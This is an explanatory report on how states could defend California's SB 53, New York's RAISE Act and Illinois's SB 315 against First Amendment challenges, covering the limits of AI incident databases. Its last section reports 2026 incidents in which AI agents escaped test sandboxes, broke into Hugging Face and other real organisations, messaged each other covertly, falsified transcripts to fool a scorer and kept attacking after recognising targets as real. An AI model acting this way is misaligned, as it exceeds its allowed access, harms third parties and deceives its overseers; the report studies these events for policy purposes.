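# AI incidents and developers' own capability findings as evidence for AI safety laws

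## What must a state prove to defend an AI safety law against a free-speech challenge?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 aim to prevent the worst accidents that advanced AI could cause. They apply to the few companies that build the most powerful ("frontier") models, and mainly require them to publish how they assess and limit the risk of catastrophe and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts treat an order to publish as a regulation of speech, so a company that objects to one of these laws can sue. In most versions of that lawsuit, the state has to show that the harm it wants to prevent is real.

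That is hard to show for a disaster that has not happened, so a state would have to rely on two main kinds of indirect evidence. The first is the record of AI incidents, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm or an unauthorised effect in the world, and of near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not because of safeguards, intervention or luck. The second is dangerous-capability findings, which are published results on whether a model can help with, or carry out, seriously harmful acts such as making a biological weapon. Many of these findings come from the developers themselves, usually in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

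### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and review it annually. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

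SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that was already publicly available does not count. A state defending SB 53 therefore has to defend a claim about mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and evidence that AI causes smaller harms will not automatically support that claim.

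Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state, within 72 hours in New York's case. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

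Illinois's SB 315 uses the same size threshold and the same casualty and damage figures as California's law, and adds an audit requirement that the other two laws lack. From 2028, according to the law firm Akerman, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to test its compliance, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. It was awaiting the governor's signature when Akerman described it in June 2026, and a month later the news site Transformer counted it among the transparency laws that a court ruling could undo.

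The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if death or injury results, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized (which can be property damage alone, if it exceeds $1 billion), and loss of control that kills or injures someone. Only its last category, a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, includes events that cause neither injury nor damage on that scale. As written, then, the reporting duty would often not cover an AI agent that broke into another company's network, injured nobody and did modest damage. Courts would have to learn of most near misses some other way.

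### Why these laws meet the First Amendment

Constitutional objections to AI laws come in two forms. The more common one is that a company has a right to stay silent as well as to speak, and that a law compels speech when it makes the company publish a safety framework or a risk assessment. All three safety laws raise this issue.

The other form concerns what models produce. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law's definition forced developers to take sides on which kinds of unequal treatment are acceptable. The federal government joined the suit against Colorado, and the state repealed the law before it took effect. How far the First Amendment protects a model's output is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined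 in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. The three safety laws mostly avoid this problem because they do not regulate the content of a model's output. A law that stopped a company from releasing a model, or required it to make the model refuse certain questions, would face the problem directly.

### The three standards of review

How much a state must prove depends on which standard the court picks, and the choice often decides the case.

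Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate the content of speech. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, which in practice means that no less restrictive measure would work. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court required California to identify an "actual problem" and struck down its law on violent video games. Proof of harm is necessary under this test but often not sufficient. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, reviewed a California rule that minors' social media accounts hide like counts by default. The court held that the rule probably fails strict scrutiny because the state had less restrictive ways to protect children's mental health.

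Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, the middle standard, to laws that burden speech without regard to its content and to restrictions on commercial speech, which covers advertising and, more loosely, information about what a company sells. The test for commercial speech comes from *Central Hudson* (1980). If the speech is truthful and about lawful activity, the state must show that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law is no more extensive than necessary. Under later cases, the law need only be a reasonable fit, not the least restrictive means, to meet the last requirement.

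In two cases, the Supreme Court read this test to require evidence. *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) concerned a Florida rule that stopped accountants from soliciting business clients in person. The Court held that a state must demonstrate that "the harms it recites are real" and that its restriction will relieve them "to a material degree". Florida lost because it had neither studies nor anecdotes showing that such solicitation led to fraud or compromised audits. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), known as Turner I, the Court considered a federal law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Justice Kennedy wrote, in a part of the opinion that only four justices joined, that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the law will relieve them "in a direct and material way". He applied this requirement to anticipated harms as well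 as past ones, which makes it especially relevant to catastrophic risk. The Court sent the case back for more evidence.

A state must prove both that the harm exists and that this particular law reduces it, and it can prove one without proving the other. AI incidents and capability findings bear almost entirely on whether the harm exists.

The state needs some evidence, but it does not have to be of laboratory quality. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Supreme Court noted that it had let governments rely on studies and anecdotes from other places. In *Junior Sports Magazines, Inc. v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied to a California ban on advertising guns in ways attractive to minors. Nobody doubted that gun violence among minors was real, but California lost because it could not show that truthful advertisements for lawful uses of guns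 contributed to it.

The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement that left out the costs a losing client might owe. A state may compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test. The Supreme Court still requires some evidence of harm. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required of crisis pregnancy centres, it said that the harm must be "potentially real not purely hypothetical".

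Courts disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. Some judges would confine it to correcting misleading advertisements. Courts have also read "uncontroversial" more strictly since *NIFLA*. Sokhansanj and Arnold contrast a 2019 ruling that let the city of Berkeley require warnings about radiation from mobile phones with later rulings that struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. The later rulings are a bad sign for any law that would make a company state how likely an AI catastrophe is, because experts disagree widely on that question. They matter less for a law that only makes the company describe its own procedures.

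### xAI's case against California

The leading test of an AI disclosure law so far concerns a different statute, California's AB 2013. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when it was collected. xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) sued on 29 December 2025 in the federal court for the Central District of California. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague, and it asked for a preliminary injunction to suspend the law during the case.

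On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law, which xAI had challenged. His order, reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, first classed the disclosures as commercial speech because they help customers decide whether to use xAI's model or a rival's. xAI had claimed that California's real aim was to find biased data. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or any legislator's statements.

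He then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*. He was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and this case was further from that setting than most. Under *Central Hudson*, the stricter test, he found that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but had not shown that it was likely to prevail. Later evidence might show that dataset summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California demanded more than it needed. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* stresses that the ruling left the law in force without endorsing it.

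xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief, as its opponents describe it, contends that a disclosure is commercial speech only if it proposes a transaction, and that xAI has no economic motive to publish any of this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to the ingredients list on food. The organisation answers the point about motive with drug makers, who would also rather not list side effects. It wants the court to apply *Zauderer*, and relies on *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on drug-price reporting.

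xAI wants strict scrutiny, and that is where the danger to other laws lies. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for the company could reach SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The threat is greatest for SB 53, since the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind the federal courts that would hear a challenge in New York or Illinois, though judges there would certainly read them. A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and seemed sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, records.

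The panel's decision will probably deal more with the standard of review than with evidence of danger. California defends AB 2013 mainly as information for consumers, so, unlike a state defending SB 53, it does not need to prove that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### What the climate ruling suggests for safety laws

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided nine days before the xAI argument, is a better guide to how SB 53 might fare. A divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws and let the state keep requiring large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The majority held that these reports are commercial speech because they state facts about the company that matter to investors, and that the requirement probably passes intermediate scrutiny. Evidence helped the state's case, as the court credited studies that found emissions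 fell by roughly 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

The panel reached the opposite conclusion on SB 261, which requires companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw these reports as predictions about an uncertain future, mixed with value judgments on a politically contested subject. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the law probably fails. The court also rejected one of California's reasons for the emissions law, preventing misleading environmental claims, because the record did not show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead.

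The ruling did not concern AI, so applying it to SB 53 requires inference. Incident reports and descriptions of existing safety procedures resemble the emissions figures because they are facts about a company's own operations. Akerman makes a similar argument for SB 315, calling its disclosures descriptions of internal processes and external events. The required summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more open to challenge because those assessments are judgments about the future. A state could reply that a developer's assessment rests largely on tests the developer has already run on its own product, whereas SB 261 made companies speculate about future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. That reply seems fairly strong, though it would weaken if AI risk became as partisan as climate change.

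If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the voluntary system cards would weaken the state's case. The Ninth Circuit thought California could have encouraged voluntary climate disclosure instead of compelling it, and a challenger could argue that leading AI developers already publish their risk assessments without being forced to. The state's best answer would be that a company can stop publishing, or publish less, whenever the findings become inconvenient.

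A state would also need evidence comparable to the emissions studies. Incidents and capability findings may persuade a judge that the danger is real, but they provide little evidence about whether publishing a safety framework reduces it. Akerman does not expect courts to seriously consider SB 315 until the middle or end of 2027, which leaves some time to gather the missing evidence. It also reports that the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force is looking for cases to join.

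## What do AI incident databases record, and what can they not measure?

A state looking for evidence that AI causes harm would probably start with the public incident databases. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Together they hold thousands of entries, mostly from news reports.

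### How the databases collect entries

The AIID depends on volunteers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by about the middle of 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors come across an article about an AI failure and submit it. Human editors then decide whether it describes a distinct event and group articles about the same event into one entry. The AIID covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so an entry doesn't require proof. It held 1,460 incidents by about the middle of 2026, up from the 1,200 that *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted in October 2025.

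The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers. A news-intelligence service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and a language model labels each cluster an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

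The AIAAIC repository also takes submissions from the public, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that it includes public events that only "potentially" cause harm. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that merges news reports about AI failures, puts the repository at over 4,500 reports and the AIID at about 5,000. The AIID has several times more reports than incidents, so totals from different databases are comparable only if they count the same unit.

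The mix of harms in the databases is harder to determine. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025, roughly a quarter of its entries, and 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The AIID hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues report that none covers the whole database in practice. Abraham and colleagues had to use a language model to label every entry.

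AI incident databases are much more likely to record some kinds of event than others. Someone has to notice the harm, blame it on AI, keep a record and tell someone else, and then the database has to pick up the story. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States to pass all of these steps easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country to fail most of them. They also note that governments suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. This gap matters most for laws like SB 53, since an attempt to build a weapon with AI help is the kind of incident a state would want to cite.

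### Would a break-in during a test have to be reported?

Statutes define incidents more narrowly than databases do. For example, an AI agent being tested for hacking ability might get out of its test environment and enter another company's systems, where it copies some files and does modest damage but injures nobody. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test.

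| Definition | Does the break-in count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Yes | Includes alleged harm and near harm |
| AIAAIC incident | Yes, once public | Includes potential harm |
| OECD incident | Probably | Depends on whether the damage or the copying amounts to one of the four harms |
| OECD hazard | Yes, if it is not an incident | Could plausibly lead to harm |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Probably not | Requires death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of EU fundamental-rights obligations |
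| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | The other categories require injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised |
| RAISE Act "critical safety incident" | Same as SB 53 | Same definition |

Only the EU, California and New York definitions create a legal duty to report. Under the EU AI Act, the answer could change if the agent copied personal data, because a company might then have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Companies have 15 days to report an incident of that kind, compared with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

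SB 53's categories closely match those in Illinois's SB 315, so in California too the outcome would depend on what counts as deception. An agent that hid its activity from the company's monitors would probably count as deceptive, but one that openly exploited a hole in the test environment might not. The law exempts behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit this kind of deception, but a hacking test may not qualify. The developer would also be the first to judge whether the deception showed increased catastrophic risk.

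Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the Hugging Face break-in a "loss of control" because the models were pursuing a task that their developer had given them. SB 53 makes loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so nobody would need to decide whether the term applies unless the incident had killed or injured someone.

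The bill that New York's legislature first passed used a broader term, "safety incidents". eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* described these as potentially including alarming behaviour from the models themselves, which might well have covered the break-in. The legislature has since repealed that text, and the amended version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's four categories.

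*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that such definitions miss dangerous events because most require confirmed harm. The paper contrasts these definitions with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox triggers a notification. A developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon, or have the model's weights stolen, and never learn whether anyone was hurt as a result.

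The state could still learn about the test break-in another way. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York will require similar summaries. But the duty to summarize assessments does not expressly require a list of events. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and quotes the attorney general calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure is an allegation, and the CBS account does not explain how he counted.

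### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

The number of reports in a database depends on three quantities:

*reports = uses of the system × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports*

The databases supply only the total on the left. The following table uses invented numbers to show why this is a problem. In each version of the second year, reports double from 50 to 100.

| Invented example | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
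|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Second year, if use grows | 40 million | 50 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Second year, if the press pays more attention | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if the system gets more dangerous | 10 million | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |

Suppose the number of reports about an AI system in an incident database rises from 50 to 100. Reports could have doubled because the system became more dangerous, because use grew fourfold while the risk per use halved, or because journalists paid more attention while the harm stayed the same. The two totals alone don't show which of these happened.

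Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an incident database against better data. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AIID's vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a statistically significant match, so slow reporting does not explain the gap. Differences in coverage may explain part of it, since the AIID also includes some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Mileage matters too, because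 a flat count can hide a change in the rate. Raw AIID counts stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though not by a statistically significant amount.

Duplicates distort the counts further. The OECD's software processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news months later can become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. By contrast, one AIID entry can cover thousands of people. Its 12 matches for 2025 included an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which helped raise the estimated number of harms above 10,000.

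News reports also rarely establish what caused an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and written reasoning, which investigators would need to work out why it acted as it did. Even a developer with full access can struggle to find the cause. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined badly. The lack of evidence about causes is a particular problem for a state defending SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both laws exclude harm from information that was already publicly accessible. A newspaper story about a criminal who used a chatbot will seldom show whether he could have found the same information with a search engine.

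Press coverage can also generate more coverage of the same claim. In early 2026, an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as a "default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran a story whose headline credited the finding to a "study". A legal brief that cited both the AIID and the Guardian would appear to have two sources, even though the Guardian's claim came from the AIID.

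### What the 2026 monitoring papers propose

Several groups have tried to learn more from the databases by borrowing methods from public health, where officials routinely work with incomplete case counts. Mengesha and colleagues first narrow the question by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The trend is "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, "escalating" if both rise, and "unclassifiable" if the evidence is too weak.

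The paper applies the method to American users who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It estimates that such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell as a share of these conversations from about 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the paper estimates a 58.6% probability that the trend is mitigating and a 9.8% probability that it is escalating, with the remainder unclassifiable.

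These estimates are rough, and the incident databases contributed little more than a lower bound. They rely mainly on OpenAI's statement in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply that percentage to every month of both years and to every company's chatbot, so their estimate of exposure mostly tracks growth in users. The ratio of good to bad responses also comes from OpenAI's tests.

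The method did worse in the other worked cases. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. This is a serious gap for SB 53, which lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe.

Abraham and colleagues propose that experts place each type of harm in one of six phases, from no recorded occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. They first tried to assign phases to the vehicle data with a statistical model alone. Its phases for the AIID matched its phases for California's collision reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. They concluded that people who know the technology must assign the phases, with the model as one input. Their demonstration of this approach is suggestive at best. They read the AIID's entries and correctly identified Waymo's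 arrival in California, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023, but they did so in hindsight. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, which is close to what a court would want someone to prove.

Gomez and colleagues focus on harms that continue at a low level across millions of users without producing a distinct event. Banks already track fraud losses against a baseline and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI developers do the same with, for example, the share of conversations that show signs of psychological harm. Developers know how many conversations their systems have, so this would supply the denominator that incident databases lack. But the figures that developers have published so far are one-off snapshots without common definitions, and outsiders cannot easily reproduce them because the developers hold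 the data.

### What a government lawyer could fairly claim

A lawyer could use the databases to show that a type of harm occurs. Florida lost *Edenfield* with neither studies nor anecdotes, and AI incident records are at least anecdotes. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database that overcounts some events probably gives a reasonable minimum for most harms, because so many others go unreported. Since the 77 self-harm entries shrank to three cases, the lawyer should probably check for duplicates before relying on any minimum. It would also be safer to cite the court filings, official investigations and company admissions behind individual entries than the total, since an opponent will point out that the AIID accepts allegations.

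Incident counts alone do not establish that a harm is becoming more common or that it affects a given share of users. They also do not give the chance of something far worse, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. The way a particular incident happened might be evidence about that chance, but the total number of entries about deepfakes and car crashes is not.

A company challenging the law also could not treat a short list of incidents as proof that the danger is imaginary, because the list may be short for the reasons above. Official figures will not change this. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the state to produce an annual report from 2028 with anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Those totals will cover only events that meet the act's narrow definition, and the section does not require the state to publish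 how much people used the models.

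## What happened in the AI agent incidents of 2026, and how well are the facts established?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations, mostly while developers were testing the agents' hacking ability. The evidence is strongest for the July attack on Hugging Face. The company publicly described the attack before it knew who was responsible, OpenAI then admitted that its models had done it, and outside researchers read many of the agents' logs. The evidence for three breaches by Anthropic's models comes mainly from Anthropic, though a company has little reason to invent such a story about itself. The evidence is weaker for an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, because outsiders had little information to check how much of the work the AI did. The least substantiated claim, about agents infiltrating banks, comes from Arizona's attorney general, who has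 not named a bank.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from one another and from the open internet.

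In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July, when agents exploited a flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages. Once online, they broke into Hugging Face by combining login credentials that its users had left exposed with flaws in its own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets on Hugging Face's live systems, took full control of at least one machine, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold in one worker to administrator-level access across several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

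Three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how the agents cooperated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had exercises that were impossible to solve because of unnoticed mistakes in the benchmark.

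The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. It rebuilt the compromised machines and advised users to replace their access tokens. Its later forensic timeline, quoted at length in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), puts the loss of customer content at five datasets that seem to be connected with hacking benchmarks. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack.

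On 13 July the agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change. According to OpenAI, the change never reached a release or a live system. Harmful code in released software might have spread to Hugging Face's users, so this part of the attack was a near miss within the larger incident.

### Why this case is better proven than the others

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose model had attacked it. The disclosure, based on more than 17,000 recorded actions, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging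 Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account.

Two companies with different interests matched their evidence, which is much better evidence than a newspaper story about a company's blog post. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, although CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

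The METR and Redwood investigation adds something that Hugging Face could not see, namely the agents' written reasoning. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, but they did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to do the analysis. Their access had several limits:

- OpenAI chose the dates in scope, and the researchers left out earlier incidents from training, OpenAI's handling of the attack and its planned fixes.
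- OpenAI could redact non-public information. The researchers say that, except where they note it, it redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions.
- The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".
- They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

The researchers also disclose that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their judgments about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. A challenger's lawyer could still ask about this influence, though it more plausibly led them to soften the report than to exaggerate the danger.

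The agents also falsified some of the evidence. They wrongly expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, agents had made one command look like another in places. All the falsification that the researchers saw was small in scale, so it probably doesn't affect the main findings. But it matters for whether the agents deceived their developer, and so for whether SB 53 would have required a report. The agents were trying to deceive a scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and it's unclear whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

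METR wants future investigations to go further. It distinguishes between establishing what an agent did and finding the root cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of both to take weeks or months. The August report establishes much of what happened, but the public mostly has OpenAI's explanation of the causes.

### What remains disputed about the attack

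The accounts differ on what the agents wanted. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. I trust the second account more on this point because it draws on the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither account suggests they wanted to damage Hugging Face.

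The dispute about autonomy matters more for the law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems carrying out instructions, not acting on their own (relayed in Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026). OpenAI calls the actions unintended, and Wijk and colleagues quote agents that acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before they joined in. These descriptions are partly compatible, since the agents used unauthorised means to pursue the goal that OpenAI had set.

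Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI had warnings. By its own chronology, agents reached the internet through the same internal service on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took that copy of the service offline, made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

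OpenAI's controls did not end the attack either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the attackers, and OpenAI did not link its own agents to the intrusion until 20 July. Many agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. A state could therefore cite OpenAI's own report as evidence that a leading developer failed to notice a serious incident for about a week.

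### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incident dated from April.

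All three incidents happened in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

The most serious harm came from four runs of one exercise with Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, Claude's reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but the attack continued.

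In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry from which Python programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then convinced itself again that everything was simulated.

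In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it inferred that the company was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better in this situation, but warns against drawing that conclusion from three uncontrolled cases.

Most of the evidence for these breaches comes from Anthropic. It did not name the victims, and the two it had reached by publication had not noticed anything. Irregular took part in the review, but it had a stake in the outcome because its test environment was involved. Anthropic said it was discussing a review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. PyPI's records could provide another check, since its security systems removed the package automatically.

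Anthropic's account of the events is easier to accept than its interpretation of them. The company says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. The mistaken connection supports this, but Opus 4.7's persistence fits it less well, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour.

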